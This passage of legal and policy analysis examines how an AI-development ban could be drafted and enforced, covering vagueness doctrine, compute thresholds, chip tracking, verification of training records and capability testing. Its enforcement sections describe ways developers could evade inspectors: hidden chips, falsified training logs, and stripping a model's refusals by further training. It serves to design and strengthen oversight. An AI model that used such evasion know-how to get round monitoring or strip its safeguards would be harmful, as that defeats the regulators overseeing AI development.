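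The Court rejected the government's argument that the clause must be clear at least for crimes that are obviously dangerous. It had once struck down a law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly be unreasonable. The drafters of an AI ban therefore cannot save a vague definition by describing a machine that everyone would call superintelligent. However, the Court did not question the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant did on a particular occasion.

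The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions, Attorney General v. Dimaya* (2018) applied the same reasoning to deportation. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful resident from the Philippines with two burglary convictions, under a similar clause about crimes that by their nature involve a "substantial risk" of force. It argued for a looser vagueness test because deportation is a civil matter. Four of the five justices in the majority rejected that argument because deportation is such a severe penalty, and the fifth, Neil Gorsuch, saw little reason why civil laws in general should give people less notice than criminal ones. A company facing the bill's "corporate death penalty" would surely cite this case. A court might reply that dissolving a company is less grave than deporting a person, but the government could not count on a lenient test just because it sued rather than prosecuted.

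### How the bill's phrases would fare

"Could lead to" comes closest to the clause that the Court struck down in *Johnson*. If the government charged a company over a trait that is not on the bill's list, such as a model's ability to remember its work for months, the judge would have to imagine how a system with that trait might develop into a superintelligence, including what later inventions it would need and who would control it. One expert might describe a short path, while another might say that it would take ten more discoveries. Judges can draw on many past cases when they assess burglary, but no AI system has ever become a superintelligence. The word "could" also sets no minimum probability, so a 1% chance might be enough.

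Another difficulty is deciding how remote an injury can be from a crime and still count. In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court found no answer in the statute. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed only with the result, thought that possessing a shotgun was too remote from any injury because someone still had to decide to use it. Any path from a current model to superintelligence would likewise require a great many further decisions.

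The prohibition would probably still be too vague even though the judge would be assessing a real model rather than an imaginary typical system. The government could fairly reply that the Court relied on this distinction when it approved of "substantial risk" laws. But in a reckless driving case, the court knows how the defendant drove and has long experience of what such driving causes. In the AI case, it can examine the model but has to imagine almost everything that comes afterwards.

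The objection to "could lead to" largely disappears if the six listed traits are the whole category, but if they are only examples, the list may make the prohibition vaguer. In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that "shades of red" is clear by itself but confusing at the end of a list that includes navy blue. Hacking and automating research have little in common as skills, so a judge would struggle to say what a seventh trait should look like. A court therefore has good reason to read the list as complete if it reasonably can. If it cannot, it might strike down the general words and keep the six traits, much as the Court struck down the catch-all in *Johnson* but left the four named kinds of crime in force.

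"Most domains or tasks" is more definite about quantity, because "most" means more than half, but the total still depends on who divides up the tasks. The Court remarked in *Johnson* that even clear laws produce close cases, and that a stronger sign of vagueness is judges disagreeing about what kind of inquiry they are conducting. Two judges who credit a model with 49 and 51 of an agreed 100 tasks have a close case. If one counts occupations and the other counts school subjects, they are conducting different inquiries, and the phrase is vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. A company whose system outperformed everyone at nearly everything might still lose that challenge, because the Court held in *Hoffman Estates* that people whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it as vague for others. Lower courts still use that rule, though it is hard to reconcile with *Johnson*.

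"Greatly accelerate" is the most likely of the three to survive a vagueness challenge. It concerns a real system, and the Court has long accepted that a person's fate may depend on whether they judge a matter of degree correctly. But the bill does not specify what has to get faster. With a model's help, engineers might write code three times as fast but finish their experiments no sooner, because they are waiting for chips. If Congress specified what to measure, "greatly" would be no vaguer than "substantial" is in dozens of existing laws.

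### The European test

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and most other European states, forbids punishing people for something that was not an offence when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that people must be able to foresee what will count as an offence. Its leading case on professionals is Cantoni v. France (1996). French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of selling products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacists were allowed to sell. He argued that the legal definition of a medicinal product was too vague for him to know which products these were.

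The judges ruled against him. They accepted that general laws cannot be absolutely precise, and held that an offence can be foreseeable even if someone needs legal advice to work out what it covers. They especially expected people in business to seek such advice, since they should take particular care over the risks of their work. An AI company would struggle to claim that it could not afford it.

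But a lawyer can give useful advice only if there is enough existing law to base it on. France's highest court had already taken a clear position on products like the ones in the supermarket, so a lawyer could have warned the manager. In the first year of the British bill, a lawyer would find no judgment on who the "relevant human authorities" are. The company might be able to foresee that a system built to disable police computers was illegal, but not know whether the law also covered a system that merely resists the company's own safety team.

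Unlike American judges, who can strike down a vague statute, British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can read it narrowly to fit the Convention, or declare it incompatible and leave Parliament to change it. A vague British ban would therefore probably stay in force in some narrower form. Neither the company nor the officials enforcing the ban would know how narrow until a court decided.

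### Would a fuzzy ban still work?

A ban that survives in court may still fail to stop anyone. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernández says she thinks outcome-based bans act too late and fuzzy definitions invite companies to work around them. She was partly answering Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), he doubts that the difficulty of defining AGI rules out a ban, because murder law already depends on what the killer intended and believed. He calls himself a layman on policy and offers this as a guess.

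His example of intention only partly supports him. Intention is hard to prove, but its meaning is fairly clear, so the example shows that courts can handle hidden facts, not that they can apply vague terms. He mentions a better example in passing: a killer who pleads self-defence must have believed on *reasonable* grounds that his life was in danger. "Reasonable" is open-ended, and courts apply it every day. Hernández accepts that ordinary law tolerates such vagueness, but she argues that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter and might not survive a similar mistake about AGI.

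Hernández's complaint about timing does not hold for the British bill, which covers a system that can seriously damage national security even if it has never harmed anyone. It would hold for a law that applied only after a system had caused a disaster, but few serious proposals work that way. When a reader pointed out that most proposals he had seen restrict computing power or chips, Hernández agreed that her claim was "probably too broad" and said she had meant campaigners' language.

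Her argument about avoidance is harder to dismiss. She compares AI companies to multinationals that arrange their affairs to stay just within tax law and, by her rough guess, escape 80% of its intended effect. A ban on superintelligence that companies could avoid to that extent would be nearly useless. But tax codes are among the most precise laws, and much tax planning works because of that precision. An adviser who knows that a rule applies at 50% ownership will suggest owning 49%. Britain responded in 2013 with a deliberately general rule against abusive tax arrangements, which officials can use when a scheme complies with every detailed rule but nobody could reasonably defend it.

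A commenter with experience of tax practice in Tokyo told Hernández that Japan's tax authority goes further. It keeps some legal limits ambiguous, publishes answers to companies' questions, and refuses to be bound by those answers when a company exploits them in bad faith. He says this leaves companies less able to go right up to the limit, but that is one practitioner's impression. Hernández worries that the method is subjective and that companies would move dangerous projects abroad. The method would also be hard to combine with American criminal law. The commenter describes officials punishing breaches of the law's spirit "regardless of the law's text", and an American court would not imprison an engineer on that basis.

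Benson-Tilsen makes a different case for an imperfect ban. He thinks outlawing AGI research would slow it even if people could physically evade the law, because researchers want to publish and have society approve of their work. That seems plausible for many scientists, though less so for a company with billions of dollars at stake. He adds that research might slow if the FBI felt it had a mandate to investigate AGI projects, even if it had to find some loosely related crime to charge. That might well frighten people, but it is close to the arbitrary enforcement that the American test is meant to prevent.

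### When precision is worth paying for

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic analysis of the choice between rules and standards. A fixed speed limit is a rule, because officials work out its content before people act. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, which gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides a case. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would decide and every court has to work it out. Rules are therefore better for conduct that happens often and in much the same way, and standards are better for conduct that is rare or varied.

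Suppose a precise rule for AI costs $10 million to research and write, and $100,000 each time somebody applies it. A standard costs nothing to write but $2 million each time it is applied, mostly in experts' fees. After five decisions the standard is slightly cheaper overall, at $10 million against $10.5 million, but from the sixth onward the rule is cheaper. If the technology changes so quickly that officials have to rewrite the rule every year, the rule saves money only if people need at least six decisions a year. That count includes the decisions companies make privately when they ask a lawyer about a planned training run, so it could easily be in the dozens.

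On this reasoning, precise rules suit training runs, chip clusters and the release of new models, because companies do these things repeatedly. A standard better suits a system that could overthrow a government, because such a system would be rare and nobody can describe it well in advance. Kaplow's analysis also supports part of Hernández's complaint. A standard becomes clearer as courts decide cases, but this helps only if society can tolerate the early mistakes. The Supreme Court spent nine years and five cases on the clause in *Johnson* before it struck the clause down. If a court took nine years to settle what "could lead to" means, somebody might already have built the system that Congress wanted to prevent.

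### How drafters can repair vague wording

The simplest way to fix S. 5493 is to make its list exhaustive, by providing that a precursor characteristic "means only" the six traits. Congress could also fix the main definition by attaching a schedule of, say, 100 tasks and covering any system that outperforms the median qualified professional on at least 51 of them. Everyone would then know what to measure, though a company could avoid the definition by deliberately leaving its system poor at 50 of the tasks.

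A closed list can also be clear but fail to target what is dangerous. Hernández cites the former American ban on assault weapons as an example of properly drafted law. It named particular models and features and limited magazines to ten rounds. One of her readers objects that many of the listed features made a rifle look military without making it deadlier, and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A list of AI traits could have the same flaw if legislators choose whatever is easiest to describe.

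Another reader suggests reversing the list, so that the law treats every system as AGI unless it is verifiably incapable. A developer would qualify for the exception by training only on narrow data, such as protein structures, or by getting a regulator's approval. A list of permitted systems gives good notice because a company can check whether its system is on it. But the law would ban anything the drafters forgot to include. A sceptic in the discussion pointed out that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would cover a glass of tap water. Drafters could avoid most such absurdities by exempting small models and any kind of software that existed before a certain date.

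Lists and numbers go out of date, so someone needs the power to change them. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, sets the threshold for an advanced system at 10²⁶ training operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, which takes effect only if Congress approves, according to the legislative tracker CongressDocket. Congress would keep control, but approval might take years. American drug law is faster. The Attorney General can temporarily ban a newly invented drug that poses an imminent hazard, and the ban lapses unless officials extend it or complete the full procedure. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in Touby v. United States (1991), although people could go to prison for breaking a temporary ban.

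An expiry date makes officials reconsider a limit that may have become too strict or too lax. But the limit may also lapse when nobody is paying attention or when legislators cannot agree. The assault weapons ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. For AI, it would be safer to keep the old limit in force until officials publish a new one. Any stricter limit could apply only to later conduct, because American and European law forbid punishing people under a criminal rule that did not exist when they acted.

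Advance rulings help with cases that no list anticipates. A company describes its planned system to the regulator, which answers in writing before training starts, and the answer protects the company as long as the description was complete and true. American tax officials already give taxpayers such rulings. Letting companies ask also makes the law easier to defend against a vagueness challenge, because in *Hoffman Estates* the Supreme Court counted a business's ability to seek clarification in the village's favour. The regulator should publish its answers with trade secrets removed, so that smaller companies can learn from them. Each ruling would also need to expire if tests later revealed an ability that the company had not described.

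Finally, drafters can keep a broad ban and attach a precise presumption to it. The EU's AI Act does this for the general-purpose models it regulates most closely. It defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and society. Hernández calls this definition workable, although it is imprecise. It works largely because the Act also presumes that a model has the relevant high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A company whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that the model is an exception, and officials can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An AI ban could use the same structure, so that a developer who trained a model just under the threshold to avoid the presumption would still face the broad ban.

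American criminal courts restrict presumptions that relieve a prosecutor of proving an element of the crime, so this structure is safer in civil proceedings. Congress could therefore reserve prison for people who exceed a published numerical limit or build a system with a listed trait, and let the new department use the broad definition to obtain court orders that stop a project. A judge who found the broad wording uncertain could then order a company to pause while experts examined the system, without deciding whether anyone should have known the system was illegal.

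## Can a limit on training compute be enforced, and how would a breach be shown?

A limit of 10²⁴ operations is much less vague than "most domains or tasks", provided the statute defines what to count. But an enforcer has to work out the total for a training run from other facts, because no meter in a data centre shows it. The enforcer can calculate it fairly accurately from the size of the model and the amount of training data, if somebody kept honest records of them. Without those records, the enforcer has to estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, which can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

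### Calculating the size of a training run

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes in training. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more, so each weight needs about six operations per token.

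Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁴

This is just above the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 H100s would finish the run in about 29 days. The same rate gave the earlier figure of nearly five years for 16 chips to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could do it in two years, because they assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that the chips run at half their maximum speed instead of about 40% of it.

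N must be the number of weights that the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues report. An investigator who used the total number of weights would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high.

The formula also omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, often a few per cent of the total. The company in the example is less than 1% over the limit, so its lawyers would examine every such approximation. A statute could avoid this argument by making 6ND the legal measure for language models, even though 6ND only approximates the number of operations the chips performed.

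### When the chips are the only evidence

Suppose the company has no usable records, and investigators know only that 1,000 H100s ran for 29 days. An H100 can theoretically perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. In practice they achieve less, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The share of the maximum that they achieve is called utilisation. It ranges from below 1% to around 90% across different kinds of work, and developers commonly achieve about 50% in training, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

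If utilisation was 30%, the company performed 7.5 × 10²³ operations and stayed within the limit. If it was 50%, the company performed 1.25 × 10²⁴ and exceeded the limit by a quarter. If the experts on both sides accept a range of 30% to 60%, a run on these chips is clearly legal if it took less than 19 days and clearly illegal if it took more than 39. For a run of between 19 and 39 days, a civil court might find a breach more likely than not, because 50% utilisation is common. A criminal court should acquit unless the prosecutor has other evidence. The prosecutor would also have to rule out, or allow for, the possibility that the run used 8-bit numbers.

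If enforcers charged only companies well over the limit, much as police often allow a margin for error in speed readings, companies would soon learn the margin and treat it as the real limit. MIRI's draft does better by requiring approval for any training run above 10²² operations. Even at 1% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would perform 2.5 × 10²² operations in 29 days. A company that ran them that long without approval would have broken the agreement whatever the exact total, although investigators would still have to show that the chips were training a model and not just running one.

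### What counts towards the total

The 2023 treaty draft by Miotti also starts with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but unlike MIRI's, it defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, so a company could argue that it had performed hardly any of the operations that the treaty limits. For MIRI's limit, Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. A run of 6 × 10²³ operations on 32-bit numbers is legal under Miotti's definition, but MIRI's presumably counts each operation as two, so the run would exceed the limit at 1.2 × 10²⁴.

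A statute must also say whether repeated operations count toward the limit. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can raise the work from six operations per weight per token to about eight. With 2 trillion tokens instead of 2.4 trillion, the 70-billion-weight model needs 8.4 × 10²³ operations without repetition and 1.12 × 10²⁴ with it. Counting only the original operations would be fairer, because repeating them does not make the model more capable. But repeated operations also use electricity, so an enforcer who relies on power readings has to estimate how much of the work was repetition.

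Long training runs often stop and restart, so the total should include all computation from the first random weights to the finished model, even if the company paused for a month or moved to another data centre. Sometimes a developer abandons a week's work and goes back to an earlier saved version. Counting the abandoned week makes the total easier to prove, but it penalises a company for unreliable chips. If a developer merges two separately trained models by averaging their weights, the law should add their totals. Otherwise a developer could combine two runs of 6 × 10²³ operations each into a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and neither run would exceed the limit.

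Compute is harder to count in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, while training on it takes about six. If the model makes ten attempts of equal length and learns from one, generation uses 20 operations per weight for every six used in training. MIRI's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but refers to a process that "optimizes" the weights, so a developer could dispute whether generating the attempts counts. In this example, including generation makes the total more than four times as large.

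The same question arises with synthetic data, which is training material that another model has written. A workable rule would count the compute used to generate the data if the developer generated it for this run, and ignore text that already existed. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, needs its own rule. If the law ignores the compute used to train the large model, a company can transfer much of that model's ability to a small one with little additional compute. But adding the large model's compute to the small model's total would make even a tiny model illegal for having learned a single skill from a large one. Drafters could instead require approval to distil any model that is itself above the limit.

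For similar reasons, a law should not count the original training toward the total when someone fine-tunes another company's model. Otherwise, a hobbyist could break the law with an hour's work. MIRI's draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it limits to 10²³ operations. That is enough to train a 70-billion-weight model on another 240 billion tokens, a tenth of the data in the first example. The draft should also specify whether the limit applies to the model's total or to each new owner separately. If it applies to each owner, five companies could each use 9 × 10²² operations on the same model and stay within the limit, though the model would receive 4.5 × 10²³ in all.

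### How a fixed limit loses its meaning

The faster developers learn to do more with the same compute, the sooner a fixed limit becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level falls by a factor of about three each year. Its estimates ranged widely, from a halving every five months to one every fourteen. The study also measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to skills such as hacking.

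The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to match today's 10²⁴-operation model in a 29-day run, if progress continued at these rates.

| Years from now | Halving every 14 months | Threefold fall each year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 550 | 330 | 190 |
| 2 | 300 | 110 | 36 |
| 3 | 170 | 37 | 7 |
| 5 | 51 | 4 | less than 1 |

Even the last column may understate how fast compute requirements fall. Researchers at MIRI have since argued that they fall considerably faster when developers are catching up with an existing model. This catch-up rate is the one that matters for a limit, because a violator only has to match abilities that others have already shown to be possible.

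Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. After such a jump, a limit that officials review once a year could be badly out of date for months.

Training compute is also an unreliable guide to which of a single company's models is more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. If that estimate is right, a limit set between the two amounts would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the stronger model. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, and a limit on training compute does not count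 the compute used for that.

Lowering the limit every year would compensate for some of this. Miotti's treaty provides for at least one review a year, on the understanding that the limits will have to fall. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Since a stricter limit can apply only to later conduct, exempting runs already under way would be fairest. Miotti's treaty bans possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, so it would need a further exception for anyone, such as a hospital, who bought a model while it was still legal.

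Each cut to the limit also makes enforcement harder. To keep up with a threefold fall every year, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, and 16 H100s could perform that many operations in a week. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller groups of chips than MIRI's draft covers. Scher and colleagues expect that, without limits on research, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. When they published the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still thought it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

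Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they choose a limit on training compute because officials can apply it before training. Although compute is only loosely connected with danger, a low limit can work if legislators accept that it will ban many harmless models. A fixed limit therefore looks defensible for perhaps two or three years, particularly if research is also restricted. After that, legislators would have to choose between a limit that misses dangerous models and one that inspectors can hardly enforce.

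### Finding the chips

Many current ideas for checking training runs come from *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights being trained, that developers keep a record of each run, and that inspectors compare the two. Inspectors would also track chips so that nobody could build up a secret supply.

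Baker and colleagues have worked out this approach in much more detail. An inspector has to establish that declared runs happened as described and followed the rules, that the known chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no large groups of unknown chips. A violator will exploit whichever of these is hardest to check. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check all this. The three technical ones are security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it rests on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, not on trials in data centres.

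They also limit their claims to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the rate used here, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Their methods are therefore better suited to the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ than to MIRI's limit.

A chip register is the simplest first step. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to list every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with its location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Each country would update its list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction.

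A chip register shows who could have trained a large model, but not whether anyone did. Inspectors can use it to clear a suspect whose chips could not have performed enough operations in the time available. Its main weakness is undeclared chips. Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few factories make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories in the world make the main processor. But inspectors would also have to trace the millions of chips that companies already own. Governments could set up a register now with ordinary reporting laws and sales records, though nobody has tested how complete it would be.

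### Satellite images and power

Satellite images can reveal undeclared data centres, because large ones need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. According to Scher, one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them use as much as a medium or large town. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips are easy to find and 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, which is enough H100s to break their limit in a month, and they think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Governments can use satellites today, but they cannot tell from a picture of a building what the chips inside are calculating. Baker and colleagues treat images as a supplement that can help inspectors decide where to look.

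Power meters inside a declared data centre can show when the chips were busy, and the pattern of power use may help to distinguish training from running a finished model. Calculating the number of operations from the electricity used is much harder, because the energy a chip needs for each operation depends on its speed and temperature, the number format, and how often it fetches data from memory. One reading may therefore be consistent with several totals of operations.

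Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip-hours a company used with the chip-hours its declared work should have needed. Suppose a company declares a run of 8 × 10²³ operations, and meters show that its H100s were active for 700,000 chip-hours (1,000 chips for 29 days). At 50% utilisation, the declared run should have taken about 450,000 chip-hours. The other 250,000 would be enough for another 4.5 × 10²³ operations, which could take the company over the limit. But the declared run might have used all 700,000 chip-hours if the chips ran at 32% utilisation. Inspectors would need to see the company's software or re-run part of the work to tell the difference.

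Small errors matter more in large data centres. If inspectors can account for 95% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the other 5% equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days. More precise readings might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of new devices. Ordinary electricity meters already exist, but the sensors and calculations required to account for nearly all of a data centre's work still need development.

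### Workload logs

Developers' software normally records the number of chips, the amount of data processed and the progress of training. If these logs are genuine, an investigator can put the figures into C = 6ND and calculate total compute to within a few per cent. But the developer controls the logs and could change or delete them, so investigators need a way to obtain and authenticate them, which a later section covers.

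Security features in the chips could solve part of this problem by signing each record with a secret code that the owner cannot read. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually be the most precise method, because the chip would record which program and data it used. But it would require chips that even a government owner could not tamper with, and current chips are unlikely to meet that standard. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Owners might have to replace chips with hardware flaws, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

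Separate devices could instead record a sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors could add some of these devices to existing data centres and would not have to trust the chips. But the most complete versions require new networking hardware, and the records are useful only if the data is unencrypted or inspectors have the key. Scher and colleagues expect secure chip features to take another two to five years to develop, based on an earlier study by Onni Aarne and colleagues. They hope that adding such features to existing chips would take one or two years, if inspectors already know where the chips are.

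### Checking a training record by repeating part of it

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. An inspector can choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one, and repeat the declared training steps with the same data and code. If the result closely matches the later checkpoint, that part of the record is probably true. Perfect matches are often impossible because chips can give slightly different results each time. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with those caused by a false record.

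Suppose a record has 1,000 such segments and 50 of them are false. An inspector who repeats 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, using 6% of the original run's compute. If only one segment is false, the chance is 6%. Inspectors therefore need tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment. Dami Choi and colleagues proposed one in 2023. It checks whether the model has memorised the data it has just seen, as models tend to do in real training. Researchers have tested these methods only in limited experiments, and somebody may find new ways to fake a record. Some of the checks also work less well for reinforcement learning, where the model produces new data during training.

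A successful check shows that the declared run happened, but the company may also have done work it didn't declare. If the check fails, the record is wrong, though the real run may still have been within the limit. A statute should therefore make it a separate offence to keep a false record or no record. Inspectors also need access to the weights, data and code, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on a small computer cluster that the inspectors operate in a building the company guards. The inspectors could then trust the result, and the company could make sure that little other information left the building.

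### What inspectors could do before these methods are ready

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of measuring them. Chips training a model together must exchange much more data than chips running a finished model. An agreement could therefore require data centres to split their chips into small groups with only slow connections between them. Inspectors would then check cables and network settings, which is easier than reconstructing what the chips computed. Scher describes this approach as early-stage work, and it would become less effective if developers got better at training over slow connections.

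MIRI's draft also covers data centres where none of this gives enough assurance. Under *Article VII*, a public version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, owners must switch off the chips, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Proving that a chip was on is much easier than proving what it calculated. But Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the technical methods until substantial further research is done, so inspectors who applied the rule strictly today might have to shut down many data centres that only run existing models, which the agreement is supposed to allow. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid this by giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, though nobody has yet shown that human inspectors could recognise a forbidden training run in a busy data centre.

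## Can tests of a model's abilities prove that it crossed a legal threshold?

A compute limit misses a growing number of dangerous models every year, so legislators may prefer to limit what a model can do. The American bill already does this through precursor traits, and the British bill does it through "skills". To enforce such a limit, officials need a capability evaluation that a court will accept, but the result can depend as much on how testers set up the evaluation as on the model.

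Suppose a statute bans any model that "can break into a well-defended computer network". Testers build 50 practice networks, and the model gets into 25 of them. The company will say that the networks were badly defended, that the testers gave the model tools its customers don't have, or that 25 out of 50 is not enough. A court will struggle to resolve these objections unless the statute or a regulation settled the details beforehand.

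### What the rules must fix before the test

The choice of tasks matters most, because a network that runs out-of-date software is easier to break into than a bank's. The tasks should also be new to the model, since a model trained on published solutions may repeat them. But companies need fair notice of what is illegal, and secret tasks make that harder. Examiners for professional qualifications handle this problem by publishing a syllabus and past papers but keeping next year's questions secret. An AI regulator could do the same, and a judge could let the defence study the secret tasks under a confidentiality order.

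Testers also need a harness, the software that gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Without one, a language model can only produce text. The harness determines whether the model can use the internet, run programs, or keep notes from one step to the next. The regulation should also specify which version of the model to test. A public version may refuse to attack a network even though it has the skill, and someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the refusals with a little more training.

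A model's test result depends on how much work the testers do and how many attempts the model gets. One team may spend an afternoon writing prompts, while another spends a month and trains the model on similar tasks. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A hacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so it seems right to count the best of 20 attempts for hacking. For bookkeeping, where each mistake costs money, the average is more informative. A regulator can cap the testers' effort with a budget, but a budget in dollars will buy more attempts each year as computing gets cheaper.

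If the statute compares the model with people, it has to specify which people, how long they get and what tools they may use. The pass mark has to allow for chance. On a test of 50 independent tasks, a model that succeeds half the time in the long run will usually score between 36% and 64%. With 500 tasks, the range narrows to about 46% to 54%. If the pass mark is 50%, a company that wants a low score or an official who wants a high one could repeat the shorter test until they got it. The regulation should specify in advance which run counts.

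### Success proves more than failure

If a model breaks into a practice network without human help and the testers record every command, the recording shows that the model can do it under those conditions. A model that fails on all 50 networks may still have the ability, because the testers may not have used the prompts or tools needed to bring it out.

Capability evaluations are generally better suited to proving that a model has a forbidden ability than to proving that it lacks one. They are therefore more useful to a prosecutor than to a company that has to show its model is safe, and drafters should consider this when they assign the burden of proof. Some successes still prove little, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer or remember a published one. Some failures are also fairly good evidence that a model lacks an ability, for example when skilled testers spend months on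 it and are paid more if they succeed.

The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

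The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

Astra's Standard score also depended on its reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works on a problem before it acts. Astra scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning, 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at the highest setting, so more reasoning did not always help. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. A regulation that capped spending at $20,000 would therefore have allowed the higher-scoring run and excluded the lower-scoring one.

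In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Someone relying on the leaderboard would have thought the game was far beyond Sol's abilities.

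For a ban on what a system *can* do, the higher score seems the better evidence. The Standard harness serves a different purpose, comparing models from different companies, and people do confuse the two. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A prosecutor who made the same comparison would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two models.

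The company might reply that the harness, rather than the model, has the forbidden ability. Testers can check this by running a weaker model in the same harness. If the weaker model fails, the harness alone cannot explain the success. The company's argument is stronger when the harness contains specialised tools, such as a program that already knows how to break into a particular kind of network. Drafters could avoid most of the dispute by defining a "system" as the model together with any software that its developer supplies or that is widely available.

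ARC Prize's comparison with people also shows how much a human baseline depends on its definition. The organisation tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline leaves out anyone who gave up, so it describes successful players rather than the public as a whole. Under a statute about "human cognitive performance", the two sides would probably argue over whether to count those who failed.

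### How the scoring of cheating changed one model's result

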